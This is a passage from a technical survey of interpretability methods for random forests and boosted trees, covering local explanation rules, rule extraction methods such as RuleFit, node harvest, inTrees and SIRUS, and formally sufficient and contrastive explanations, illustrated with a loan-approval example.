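The search in gbt-HIPS deals with part of this problem. High debt alone would fall short of a demanding reliability target, so the search would then add the missed payment. However, the search checks the rule only against the training cases, and the rule can still fail for an unusual combination of values. *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) reports such failures for CHIRPS and Anchors in a forest that detects forged banknotes from four measurements, each scaled from −1 to 1. For one note, the CHIRPS rule was "if variance is above 0.23, then fake", and the Anchors rule was the same with a cut-off of 0.42. Changing another measurement, kurtosis, to −1 while leaving the variance alone made the forest reclassify the note as genuine.

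Failures like this seem to be rare among real banknotes, since CHIRPS rules averaged 99.3% precision on that data set. Whether that is enough depends on the use. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) argues that such "loose explanations" raise concerns wherever safety is critical.

Necessity is harder to deal with. For applicant A, the missed payment has the highest score. The lender refuses all 350 applicants who missed a payment, so the search stops there and the rule leaves out A's high debt. The lender also refuses everyone with high debt, so A would have been refused even with a clean record. Reversing the missed-payment condition wrongly suggests that A would probably have got the loan, because it lowers the precision from 100% to 38%, which is an average over all 650 applicants with clean records. A could therefore draw the wrong lesson from the rule, even though it is true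 of every applicant it covers.

### Keeping just enough paths to fix the vote

Unlike CHIRPS, Mollas and colleagues' method, LionForests, sets a minimum number of paths that its rule must satisfy. If more than half the trees vote for a class, that class wins however the others vote, so when 89 of 100 trees voted for the prediction, the rule needs to preserve only 51 of those votes. LionForests discards the surplus paths, which removes some features from the rule and widens the ranges of others.

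Suppose a forest of five trees refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 47%:

| Tree | Conditions on the applicant's path | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio above 38% | Refuse |
| 2 | Debt ratio above 40% | Refuse |
| 3 | Debt ratio above 42% | Refuse |
| 4 | Debt ratio above 45%, income below $30,000 | Refuse |
| 5 | No missed payment | Approve |

The forest needs only three votes to refuse an applicant. A rule that preserved all four refusal votes would require a debt ratio above 45% and an income below $30,000. Leaving out tree 4 removes the income condition, and the three remaining conditions all hold when the debt ratio is above 42%. Anyone above 42% follows the same paths through trees 1, 2 and 3, so the forest refuses them regardless of income or payment history.

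Choosing paths is harder with hundreds of trees. LionForests first finds which features tend to appear together on the paths, and adds features to the rule until enough paths use only those features. It can then group similar paths, keep the largest groups and drop any surplus paths at random. With the best settings, this removed between 26% and 42% of the features on six classification data sets. It also widens the ranges. In a banknote forest with 50 trees, the supporting paths limited one measurement to between 0.21 and 0.29, and dropping ten of them would have widened the range to between 0.15 and 0.40.

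The algorithm can discard fewer paths when there are more than two possible classes. If 100 trees split their votes 45, 35 and 20 among three classes, the rule must preserve 91 paths, including some from trees that voted for the losing classes. The nine omitted paths all come from the smallest group, and even if those nine trees switched to the runner-up, it would have only 44 votes. Numerical predictions involve no vote, so the user sets an acceptable error, and the algorithm assumes that each omitted tree could move to its most distant leaf. *Local Multi Label Explanations for Random Forest* (2023) extends the method to models that predict several labels at once.

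### What LionForests guarantees, and at what cost

Mollas and colleagues call a rule conclusive if the prediction cannot change when a feature outside the rule takes any other value, or when a feature in the rule moves within its stated range. This guarantee covers only cases that satisfy the rule. In the five-tree example, we can't tell from the rule whether the forest would also refuse an applicant with a debt ratio of 41%. A conclusive rule can also contain unnecessary conditions. For B, LionForests would return the whole path through the loan tree, "debt ratio above 40% and no missed payment", although the first condition alone is enough. Methods that compute sufficient reasons find and remove such conditions.

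The proof also applies only to forests that count votes. Many forests average the trees' probabilities instead, including those in the scikit-learn software that LionForests uses. The votes of a majority of trees do not determine that average, so the LionForests program adds a requirement on the average probability. The published proofs do not cover this requirement.

Categorical features cause another problem. For a person a forest predicted to earn over $50,000, LionForests cut the rule from eleven conditions to four: being married, capital gains between $5,119 and $5,316.50, an age between 31.5 and 49.5, and a range for a statistical weight used in the census. The rule omits the person's native country, the United States, even though the accompanying chart shows that changing it to Mexico or "South" could change the prediction. Mollas and colleagues left these values out of the rule to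 avoid clutter, so the rule is conclusive only when read with the chart.

The example also shows the price of a guarantee. Few people have capital gains within a range of less than $200, and a census weight means nothing to the person concerned. The averages over the six classification data sets show the same pattern:

| Method | Conditions per rule | Coverage | Precision | Seconds per explanation |
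|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionForests | 7.4 | 4.2% | 100% | 1.7 |
| CHIRPS | 2.6 | 34.8% | 92.5% | 2.5 |
| Anchors | 3.7 | 18.1% | 41.7% | 48.0 |

The precision figures for Anchors are doubtful. One is 3% on a data set with four classes, where random guessing would do much better, and Anchors was slightly more precise than gbt-HIPS in the earlier experiment. The comparison with CHIRPS is more informative. LionForests' rules have no exceptions, but they are almost three times as long as CHIRPS's rules and cover about an eighth as many cases.

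### Recent work on private forests and unreliable paths

Researchers have since also moved toward looser rules. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) explains forests trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Its method compares the trees that voted for the prediction on four measures: the tree's accuracy and the coverage, precision and length of its path. It drops a tree if another is at least as good on all four and better on at least one, then merges the conditions on the remaining paths.

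When several trees test the same feature, the method keeps the loosest cut-off. Debt ratios above 38%, 40% and 42% would become "above 38%", whereas LionForests would choose 42%. An applicant at 39% satisfies the merged rule but only one of the three original conditions, so satisfying the rule does not guarantee how the trees will vote. The rule can still show which features the model uses. In an invented example, a bank's forest predicts that a customer will not default, and the rule includes the condition that she is female.

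Rules generated without privacy protection had a precision of 66% to 82% for forests of ten trees and 39% to 79% for larger ones. The forests choose their tests at random to protect privacy, which may explain some of the imprecision. On the census data, the forests' accuracy was about 75%, roughly the same as predicting the lower income for everyone, so there was little logic for a rule to capture. Adding privacy protection to the rules also changed the explanations. With ten trees, the overlap between the features in the private and non-private rules ranged from 0.39 to 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. With 1,000 trees, the overlap was at least 0.88, but Allana and colleagues attribute this to longer rules, which include more of the features.

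All these methods assume that a path supporting the prediction is worth citing. In *Decision-Path Patterns as Tree Reliability Signals*, Park (2026) estimates how far to trust each path from the most common outcome at each node. On A's path, most applicants at the root and after the debt test repay, but most at the leaf default. Park calls this a late switch. Across 36 data sets, trees were right 91.7% of the time when the most common outcome never switched along the path and 41.1% when it switched late.

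Most of that gap has little to do with reliability. Default is the rarer outcome, so almost every path that predicts it has to switch somewhere, and rare outcomes are harder to predict. Park therefore compares only trees that predict the same class with similar support from the rest of the forest. This shrinks the gap between the best and worst patterns to between 2 and 23 percentage points, and the gap is largest when the forest is almost evenly split. The best pattern also varies across data sets, so a late switch is not a warning sign in itself.

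Park turns the remaining differences into a weight for each tree's vote:

w = P(correct | support, pattern, class) / P(correct | support, class)

If trees with a given pattern are right 55% of the time and comparable trees 50% of the time, the weight is 1.1. The weights improved accuracy on 29 of the 36 data sets, but the average gain over all 36 was only 0.26 percentage points. The largest gain was 2.7 points, on mammography data. The weights could help explanations most in close cases, where a fragment method might otherwise build its rule from the less reliable paths.

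## Replacing an ensemble with a short set of ranked rules

A lender that explains each decision with a separate rule can end up with hundreds of rules, which together give no clear picture of how the model treats applicants. Rule extraction instead produces one short set of rules for everyone, which a lender or hospital can check in advance and could use in place of the ensemble.

The main argument for this approach is that an ensemble's accuracy depends on only a small part of the ensemble. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* illustrates this by predicting household income with data from 4,000 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. It measures accuracy by R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for among people outside its training data.

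| Model | Rules | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| 500 boosted trees | 32,000 | 0.55 |
| Rules extracted from the boosted trees | 10 | 0.50 |

Ten rules recover about 80% of the ensemble's advantage over the single tree. The tree has only four rules, so the comparison slightly favors the extracted rules, but they also beat small trees of equal size in tests on 25 other data sets.

Most extraction methods take candidate rules from the ensemble but fit them to the actual outcomes rather than to the ensemble's predictions. The result is a new model, and *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), which compares such methods, points out that nothing guarantees it will reproduce the forest's predictions. The rules describe a lender's decisions exactly if the lender uses them in place of the ensemble, but they may misdescribe some decisions if it keeps using the ensemble.

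### RuleFit: adding up the effects of rules

RuleFit, the method of Friedman and Popescu, treats each rule as a new yes-or-no feature:

1. It grows several hundred boosted trees of varying sizes. Most are small and give short rules, but a few are large enough to capture more complex combinations.
2. It collects the rules from all the trees, written as 0-or-1 indicators.
3. It fits a linear model, F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖrₖ(x), by choosing the coefficients that minimize

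Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ Σₖ |aₖ|

The first term measures the prediction error. The second, the lasso penalty, grows with the size of the coefficients and pushes most of them to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding rules from the model. A larger λ removes more rules.

Suppose the ensemble contains both versions of the loan tree, one that tests debt first and one that tests missed payments first. With a very small penalty, RuleFit could reproduce the four default rates like this:

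default rate = 5% + 15 points for high debt + 15 points for a missed payment + 25 points for both

Applicant A, who has both problems, gets 60%, and applicant B, who has only high debt, gets 20%. Another model gives the same predictions by starting at 20%, subtracting 15 points for applicants with neither problem and adding 40 points for those with both. The coefficients add up to 55 points in each model, so the lasso penalizes them equally, and a small change in the data could change which one it selects. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, name this as the main cause of RuleFit's instability, because rules from trees are strongly correlated and the lasso selects erratically among correlated features.

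RuleFit can also include the original features as linear terms. If every extra point on the debt ratio raised the risk by the same amount, a model made only of rules would need many cut-offs to approximate the straight line that a single linear term can represent.

The resulting model isn't always short. On 100 simulated data sets, Friedman and Popescu found RuleFit slightly more accurate on average than boosted trees, but it typically kept about 10% of its candidate rules. That would be 500 of the 5,000 available, far too many to read. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) reports that this later package produced simpler and more accurate models than the original RuleFit on four data sets. Analysts can simplify further by choosing the simplest model that predicts about as well as the best one. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data*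 (2019) reports that this made the models less complex without making them less accurate.

### How important is a rule?

Friedman and Popescu rank the rules in the finished model by importance:

Iₖ = |aₖ| × √(sₖ(1 − sₖ))

Here aₖ is the rule's coefficient and sₖ is its coverage. The square root is the standard deviation of a feature that equals 1 for a share sₖ of cases and 0 for the rest. It is largest at 50% coverage and falls toward zero for rules that apply to almost nobody or almost everybody. A rule with a coefficient of 0.30 and 25% coverage has an importance of 0.30 × 0.433 = 0.130. A rule with a coefficient of 0.60 and 2% coverage has an importance of 0.60 × 0.14 = 0.084, although its effect on the people it covers is twice as large.

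For a single case, Friedman and Popescu replace the square root with |rₖ(x) − sₖ|, the distance between the rule's value for that case and its average. For someone who satisfies both rules, the rare one scores 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588 and the common one 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225, which reverses the ranking. A lender that explained a refusal with the most important rules overall could leave out the rule that mattered most for that applicant.

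The three-rule version of the loan model gives these scores:

| Rule | Coefficient | Coverage | Importance overall | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.15 | 50% | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Missed payment | 0.15 | 35% | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.25 | 25% | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.063 |

Friedman and Popescu turn these into feature scores by dividing each rule's importance equally among its features. A's debt gets 0.075 plus half of 0.188, or 0.169, and the missed payment gets 0.191. These scores total 0.36, as do the interventional Shapley values, which are 0.15 for debt and 0.21 for the missed payment. The missed payment's Shapley value is higher than its rule-based score partly because missed payments are rarer than high debt, which equal division doesn't take into account.

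B's scores in the table do not show whether each rule raises or lowers the predicted rate, because the formula uses absolute values. High debt raises B's predicted rate by 7.5 points. The other two rules do not apply to B, and their absence lowers the rate by 11.5 points.

A rule's importance also depends on the other rules in the model, because the score measures what the rule adds to them. In the alternative version with two rules, A's rule has a coefficient of 0.40 and an importance of 0.173 instead of 0.108, even though all 1,000 predictions are the same.

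### Node harvest: averaging over groups

A RuleFit coefficient is hard to check against the data because it is an adjustment that depends on the other rules. *Node harvest* (Meinshausen, 2010) points out that the coefficient's sign and size need not match the average outcome of the cases the rule covers. For example, a rule that covers high-risk patients can have a negative coefficient if other rules have already raised their predicted risk too far.

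Node harvest works with groups instead of adjustments. Each node of a tree defines a group of training cases with a known average outcome, μ. The method collects about 1,000 nodes from a random forest, mostly with no more than two features each, and chooses a weight w for each node by minimizing

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σ w_g μ_g)²

where the inner sum covers the nodes that contain case i. No weight can be negative, and the weights of the nodes containing any one training case must add up to 1. This is a quadratic program, meaning a squared error with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. Most of the weights turn out to be zero without any added penalty. A new case's prediction is the weighted average outcome of the groups it belongs to.

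In Meinshausen's breast cancer example, node harvest kept 22 groups. One patient belonged to six of them. The share of malignant tumors in those six groups ranged from 83% to just over 97%, and the patient's predicted risk was a weighted average of the six percentages. A doctor could explain this prediction by describing what happened to similar patients. Node harvest misclassified 3.6% of new cases, compared with 3.3% for a random forest and 5.5% for a single tree.

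The method also handles missing test results. It leaves a patient out of any group that requires a missing result and bases the prediction on the patient's other groups.

Node harvest is less accurate than a random forest when the data contain a strong, detailed pattern, because averaging over a few broad groups smooths the pattern out. On Boston house prices, node harvest left 25% of the variation unexplained and a random forest left 14%. Smoothing helps when outcomes are noisy. After Meinshausen changed 20% of the labels in the breast cancer training data, the forest's error rose to 6.0% but node harvest's rose only to 4.4%. With heavy noise added to the outcomes, node harvest was also the most accurate method on most of 15 other data sets.

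### inTrees: the first rule that applies

*Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* builds an ordered list in which a single rule decides each case. It first collects the conditions along the trees' paths and recomputes their outcomes from all the training data, because each tree in a forest was trained on only a sample.

It then prunes each rule. For each condition i, starting with the last, it calculates how much the error would grow without it:

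decayᵢ = (E₋ᵢ − E₀) / max(E₀, s)

E₀ is the rule's current error, E₋ᵢ is its error without the condition, and s is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the relative increase in error is below a threshold such as 5%, the condition is removed. B's path gives the rule "if the debt ratio is above 40% and there is no missed payment, then the applicant will repay", with an error of 20%. The payment condition stays because the error would double to 40% without it, but the debt condition is removed because the error would fall to 10.8%.

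To build the list, the algorithm picks the rule with the lowest error. It breaks ties in favor of higher coverage and then fewer conditions. It removes the cases that the rule covers, recalculates the errors of the other rules on the remaining cases and repeats. It stops when no rule beats simply predicting the most common outcome. The loan tree gives this list:

1. If the debt ratio is 40% or less and there is no missed payment, predict repayment (5% error).
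2. Otherwise, if there is no missed payment, predict repayment (20% error).
3. Otherwise, if the debt ratio is 40% or less, predict repayment (20% error).
4. Otherwise, predict default (40% error).

Readers cannot take these rules out of order. By itself, rule 2 covers 650 applicants and has an error of 10.8%, but in the list it covers only the 250 who also have high debt, because rule 1 already covers the others. The list also predicts repayment for B, whom the lender refuses, because the algorithm predicts the more common outcome rather than checking for a default rate above 15%. The lender would have to attach a default rate to each rule (5%, 20%, 20% and 60%) and apply its own threshold.

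In a test on simulated data, a team won if exactly one of two particular players took part. The forest yielded 1,835 distinct sets of conditions, and inTrees reduced them to a three-line list that was always right. On 20 real data sets, its lists were significantly more accurate than single trees on 13 and less accurate on five. Those five included all three credit data sets, two of which are versions of the same records. The lists' error rates there were only 4% to 8% higher in relative terms, but a lender would gain no accuracy by growing a forest and extracting a list from it. The experiment did not compare the lists with the forests themselves.

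### SIRUS: keeping the paths that recur

SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable Rule Set) selects rules by how often they appear in a forest, on the assumption that a pattern found by many different trees is more likely to be real. Bénard and colleagues designed it in four steps:

1. Grow a random forest in which trees can split a numerical feature only at fixed quantiles, usually the nine values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. This keeps slightly different cut-offs from counting as different paths.
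2. For every path, including those that stop before a leaf, calculate the share of trees that contain it. Keep the paths above a threshold p₀.
3. Remove any rule that more frequent rules already determine. For example, "debt ratio of 40% or less" adds nothing to a model that contains "debt ratio above 40%".
4. Combine the remaining rules. Each rule gives one value for cases that satisfy it and another for cases that don't, and the model averages these values.

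Suppose SIRUS selects three rules for the loan data:

| Rule | Default rate if satisfied | Default rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 40% | 8% |
| Missed payment | 48.6% | 10.8% |
| Both | 60% | 12% |

Applicant A satisfies all three and gets an average of 49.5%, while B gets 20.9% and an applicant with neither problem gets 10.3%. The lender's decisions stay the same at a threshold of 15%, but the highest rate has fallen from 60% to 49.5% and the lowest has risen from 5% to 10.3%, because simple averaging pulls predictions toward the middle. Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with a random forest on the survival of 887 Titanic passengers and found an error of 0.17 for SIRUS and 0.13 for the forest. Their error measure depends only on whether the model ranks survivors above non-survivors, so it would not detect this narrowing of the predictions. A lender that sets interest rates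 by predicted risk would need to correct the averages.

The version for numerical outcomes replaces the simple average with a weighted sum. It fits the weights with ridge regression, which penalizes their squares and so tends to spread weight across correlated rules instead of putting it all on one. It also doesn't allow negative weights, so meeting a rule that predicts a high outcome cannot lower the total compared with failing that rule.

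In data on 442 diabetes patients, Bénard and colleagues predicted how far the disease would progress in a year. Twelve rules left 56% of the variation unexplained, compared with 55% for a random forest and 67% for a single tree. For house prices, however, six rules left 30% unexplained and the forest only 13%. Using about 50 rules reduced the 30% to 20%. So a short list can match an ensemble when the predictable pattern is simple, but not when accuracy depends on many small details. The lists were also much more stable than those of RuleFit and node harvest.

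### What frequency and importance each miss

SIRUS's ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by effect. Four of its 11 rules for predicting ozone levels in Los Angeles show the difference:

| Rule | Share of trees | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 65°F | 29% | 0.12 |
| Temperature of 65°F or more and visibility below 150 miles | 6.3% | 0.31 |
| Inversion base height below 2,110 | 6.0% | 0.14 |
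| Inversion base height below 2,960 | 5.8% | 0.10 |

The rule on temperature and visibility appears in far fewer trees than the first rule but has more than twice the weight. Selecting rules by frequency favors short ones. If 60% of trees begin by testing debt at 40%, and half of those then test missed payments among applicants with high debt, "high debt" scores 0.6 and A's full path scores 0.3, however large the combined effect is. Bénard and colleagues found that almost all the rules selected at the best thresholds had only one or two conditions. A medical model could therefore omit a rare but dangerous combination of symptoms if few trees test for it near the top.

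Importance takes the size of a rule's effect into account, but not whether the rule would reappear if the analyst grew the forest again. It can also understate the effect of overlapping rules. The two rules on inversion height are nearly the same and divide the weight between them, so each looks less important than the height itself. Frequency has a similar weakness, because if two measures of debt are interchangeable and each appears in half the trees, both score lower than a single measure would.

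Frequency is therefore better for finding patterns likely to hold up in new data, while importance is better for finding the rules that most affect a particular model's predictions. For explaining an individual refusal or diagnosis, the case-specific version of importance is more relevant than either score.

### Searching for the best set of rules

The methods described so far either limit the number of rules indirectly, through a penalty or threshold, or pick rules one at a time. Optimization methods instead search for the best set of rules under explicit limits.

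*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) treats extraction as a set partitioning problem, in which rules are chosen so that each training case falls under exactly one. Meinshausen considered the same problem but found it too hard to solve in general, so node harvest allows fractional weights. Bonasera and Carrizosa use integer programming, which searches over yes-or-no choices, and let the user decide what counts as an error.

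That choice can change the result. Suppose the lender wants three rules instead of the loan tree's four. The three that best fit the default rates, by squared error, merge everyone with low debt into one group with a rate of 8%. But the lender would then approve 100 applicants with a missed payment whom it used to refuse. If the aim is to preserve decisions, it is better to merge everyone with a missed payment into one group with a rate of 48.6%, which fits the rates less closely but leaves all 1,000 decisions unchanged.

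In their experiments, Bonasera and Carrizosa found their method competitive with other extraction methods on accuracy and fidelity, and particularly strong on structural similarity. It also handles outcomes with more than two classes, which SIRUS and node harvest do not. However, integer programs can become very slow on large data sets.

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* allows overlapping rules but limits their number or length. For each node i, a variable zᵢ is 1 if the model includes the rule that ends there and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the rule's weight. The method minimizes

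½ ‖y − Σ Mᵢwᵢ‖² + (1/2γ) Σ wᵢ²

where y holds the outcomes, measured from their average, and Mᵢ holds the node's average outcome for the cases it contains and zero for all others. The second term discourages large weights. There are three constraints:

- A rule has a weight only if the model includes it.
- The total cost, Σ aᵢzᵢ, cannot exceed a budget K. If every aᵢ is 1, K limits the number of rules. If aᵢ is the number of conditions in the rule, K limits their total length.
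- If the model includes a node, it cannot include any node below it in the same tree. On A's path, for example, the rule can stop after the debt test or continue to the leaf, but the model cannot use both.

Once the rules are fixed, a formula gives their best weights, so the hard part is choosing the rules. The exact algorithm starts with a candidate set and calculates its error. It then builds a linear function that equals the error at that set and never exceeds the error of any other set. Minimizing the maximum of all the functions built so far gives a new candidate and a lower limit on the best possible error. The algorithm repeats this until the candidate's error equals the limit, which proves that no other allowed set is better. Choosing 20 rules from 100 trees of depth three, with 1,000 training cases, took under two seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi had not finished after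 three hours. With 10,000 cases and 10,000 nodes, the exact algorithm took almost an hour.

A faster, approximate algorithm improves the rules from one tree at a time while holding the others fixed. It can produce a series of models of different sizes, which lets an analyst see where extra rules stop helping. In an example on wind data, accuracy rose quickly up to 16 rules and then leveled off. The full series took five minutes to compute for 500 trees with about 100,000 nodes in total and 15,000 training cases.

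The exact solution also comes with a statistical guarantee. With high probability, and up to constant factors, its prediction error is at most the error of the best possible model within the budget plus an extra term. When K limits the number of rules, the extra term is proportional to

σ² K D log(enp) / n

where σ² is the noise in the outcomes, D is the maximum depth of the trees, p is the number of features, n is the number of training cases and e is the base of natural logarithms. More data shrinks the term, while more or deeper rules increase it. If K limits the total length of the rules instead, D disappears. The guarantee compares the model only with other small sets of rules from the same ensemble, so it cannot show that ten rules are enough to match the ensemble itself.

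The main accuracy tests used models of 10 to 25 rules on 25 data sets with numerical outcomes. The new method's R² was about 8% higher than that of FIRE, the strongest competing method, for trees of depth three, 20% higher for depth five and 50% higher for depth seven. The advantage grows with depth because the new method can shorten rules, which FIRE cannot do. With ten rules, the median loss of R² relative to the full ensemble was around 10%, about the same as in the income survey, and the loss was even smaller for a model of intensive-care stays.

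These tests used the approximate algorithm, which has no guarantee. They also probably exaggerate the improvement over RuleFit, because they gave it only full-length rules. Friedman and Popescu's original method takes rules from every node, so it can choose short ones.

### When rules overlap or conflict

A case can satisfy some rules that raise the prediction and others that lower it. Suppose one rule adds 15 points to the predicted default rate for high debt and another subtracts 12 points for an income above $80,000. For an applicant who satisfies both, the net increase is 3 points. Quoting only the first rule would exaggerate the effect of the debt. With RuleFit, node harvest or SIRUS, a full explanation has to include every rule that affects the prediction.

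An ordered list avoids this because only one rule applies, but to understand why the thirtieth rule decided a case, a reader also has to know that the case did not match the first 29. Set partitioning removes overlaps among the training cases, but a new case could still satisfy two rules, or none, if its combination of values did not occur in the training data.

Some methods include tools for finding overlaps. Meinshausen plots each group as a circle, positioned by its average outcome and number of cases. Larger circles represent groups with more weight, and a line joins two groups when one contains the other. Highlighting a patient's groups shows whether their average outcomes are similar. inTrees counts how often pairs of conditions occur together in the forest's rules and how often those rules predict the same outcome. In the team example, the four pairs that determined the result each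 appeared in about 4% of rules and always led to the same prediction. The next most common pair appeared in 3.4% of rules but led to the same prediction only 70% of the time, which suggests it was irrelevant.

Other tools help people explore ensembles that are too large for a list. Feature graphs draw each feature as a point and connect features that the trees test one after another. RuleExplorer, a visual tool for classification ensembles, arranges tens of thousands of rules in a hierarchy and prioritizes unusual ones, so users can find rare rules that a short list would leave out.

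## Accepting only rules that guarantee the prediction

A short list of rules can describe an ensemble well on average and still be wrong about a particular applicant. Joao Marques-Silva, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev, Adnan Darwiche, Gilles Audemard and others want explanations that can be proved correct. They accept a set of conditions as the explanation of a decision only if every possible input that meets the conditions gets the same decision, and no condition can be removed without losing that guarantee. Even a path through a single small tree can fail this test, because it may contain conditions that aren't needed.

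Applicant B's path is "if the debt ratio is above 40% and there is no missed payment, then refuse". High debt alone is enough for a refusal, but a lender that copied the path into a letter would also give B's clean payment record as a reason. Applicant A's path combines two reasons that are each enough for a refusal, which hides the fact that A must fix both problems to get a loan.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

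Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, define two kinds of explanation that avoid these faults. Let κ(x) be the decision for input x, let v be the applicant's values and let c be the decision the applicant received. A set of features X is sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if it lost any feature. It answers the question "why did the lender refuse me?" A set Y is contrastive if

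for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

A contrastive explanation is a contrastive set with nothing superfluous. It answers the question "what would have to change?"

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high debt, missed payment | Refuse | {debt}, {payments} | {debt, payments} |
| B: high debt, none missed | Refuse | {debt} | {debt} |
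| Low debt, missed payment | Refuse | {payments} | {payments} |
| Low debt, none missed | Approve | {debt, payments} | {debt}, {payments} |

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could reverse the decision while the sufficient reason stayed fixed, which is impossible because a sufficient reason guarantees the decision. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a complete list of one kind yields the other.

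A contrastive explanation names the features to change but not their new values. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) gives the example of an overweight patient aged 55 or over with blood type A. A small tree classifies this patient as susceptible to a disease, and weight and blood type together form a contrastive explanation. Changing them to normal weight and type O reverses the classification, but changing them to underweight and type AB does not. Ji and Darwiche therefore also compute a stronger version that specifies which values work. The patient still couldn't use this version as advice, because people can't change their blood type.

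### Removing redundant conditions from one tree

For a single tree, a simple procedure finds a sufficient reason:

1. List every path that ends in a different decision.
2. For each of these paths, note the features on which it conflicts with the applicant's values.
3. Drop one condition from the applicant's own path. If each listed path still conflicts with a remaining condition, leave the dropped condition out. Otherwise, put it back.
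4. Repeat for the other conditions.

The loan tree has one approving path, which requires low debt and no missed payment. B conflicts with that path only on debt, so the procedure drops the payment condition and keeps the debt condition. A conflicts with the path on both debt and payment, so the procedure can drop either condition but must then keep the other. The order in which it tries them determines which of A's two reasons it finds.

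Each condition takes at most one pass through the tree, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. If we discard every set from step 2 that contains a smaller one, the remaining sets are all the contrastive explanations. There are at most as many of these as there are leaves with a different decision. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one tree, so every known algorithm can take exponential time.

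Growing a better tree would not solve the problem. If the lender merged the two high-debt leaves, which both lead to refusal, B's path would become "debt ratio above 40%". But people with low debt and a missed payment would still have "debt ratio of 40% or less" on their path to refusal. A's path would no longer mention the missed payment, although a missed payment is also sufficient for refusal.

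Izza and colleagues prove that, for some policies, any tree that represents the policy exactly has paths with redundant conditions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten problems. The tree must test the problems one after another, so an applicant whose only problem is tested last has a path with ten conditions. Nine of these say that the applicant doesn't have the other problems, and they are redundant because the last condition alone guarantees refusal.

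Redundancy was also common in their experiments, which used trees from two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) grew trees with at most six levels, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) grew deeper ones. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained a redundant feature. Izza and colleagues had published the results for individual data sets in 2020. In data on 302 heart patients, 36% of the IAI paths and 87% of the ITI paths were redundant. In a lending data set, the figures were 73% and 69%, and about a quarter of the conditions on those redundant paths were unnecessary.

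The redundant paths covered an average of 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. These percentages are calculated by weighting every combination of feature values equally, however common it is, so they do not measure how many real applicants or patients would get a redundant explanation.

The largest reductions came from very deep trees. In a tree for thyroid data, one path had 40 tests, but its sufficient reasons contained only five or six features. The data set has 21 features, so part of that reduction comes from merging repeated tests. Programs designed to produce small, optimal trees also produced redundant paths. In one such tree for tic-tac-toe, six of the eight paths were redundant, and one path with five conditions needed only two.

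Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees are not interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That conclusion seems too strong for shallow trees, where a redundant path typically has one or two unnecessary conditions. Removing them took an average of 0.06 seconds per IAI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train it. B's case is the better argument for removing them, because the unnecessary condition there was a point in the applicant's favor.

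### Why ensembles are harder

In a forest, an approval results from a combination of paths, one from each tree. To prove that high debt guarantees refusal, an algorithm must show that no applicant with high debt could follow a combination that produces an approval. Three trees with 64 leaves each have at most 262,144 combinations, and 500 such trees have at most about 10⁹⁰³.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare the difficulty of five tasks for a single tree and for an ensemble that decides by a simple or weighted vote:

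| Task | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest contrastive explanation | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find the share of inputs that keep the decision when some features are fixed | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Calculate Shapley values | Polynomial | #P-hard |

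For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to verify but can be very hard to find. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are believed to remain hard even with a tool that solves any NP problem in one step, and #P problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one. TreeSHAP avoids the difficulty in the last row because it divides the sum or average of the trees' outputs among the features, rather than the final vote, and can therefore work on one tree at a time.

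Bassan and colleagues prove that the tasks stay hard even if each tree's size is capped. Several kinds of explanation take only polynomial time, however, when there are few trees. These results describe the computation needed in the worst case, not the effort a reader needs to understand the explanation, and many real forests require less computation.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Practical methods usually use a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist. For a forest of three trees, the constraints include a variable for each tree, a₁, a₂ and a₃, which is true if that tree votes to refuse. The forest refuses when a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2. To test whether a condition is necessary, the method lets that condition's feature vary, keeps the others fixed and uses the solver to search for an input that the forest would approve.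 The method keeps the condition if such an input exists, removes it if the solver proves that none does, and then tests the next condition.

Checking a rule for boosted trees takes arithmetic as well as logic, because the prediction depends on whether the sum of the trees' outputs is above or below zero. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) writes each path as an implication, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, then this tree's output is 1". The solver then looks for an input that moves the sum to the other side of zero.

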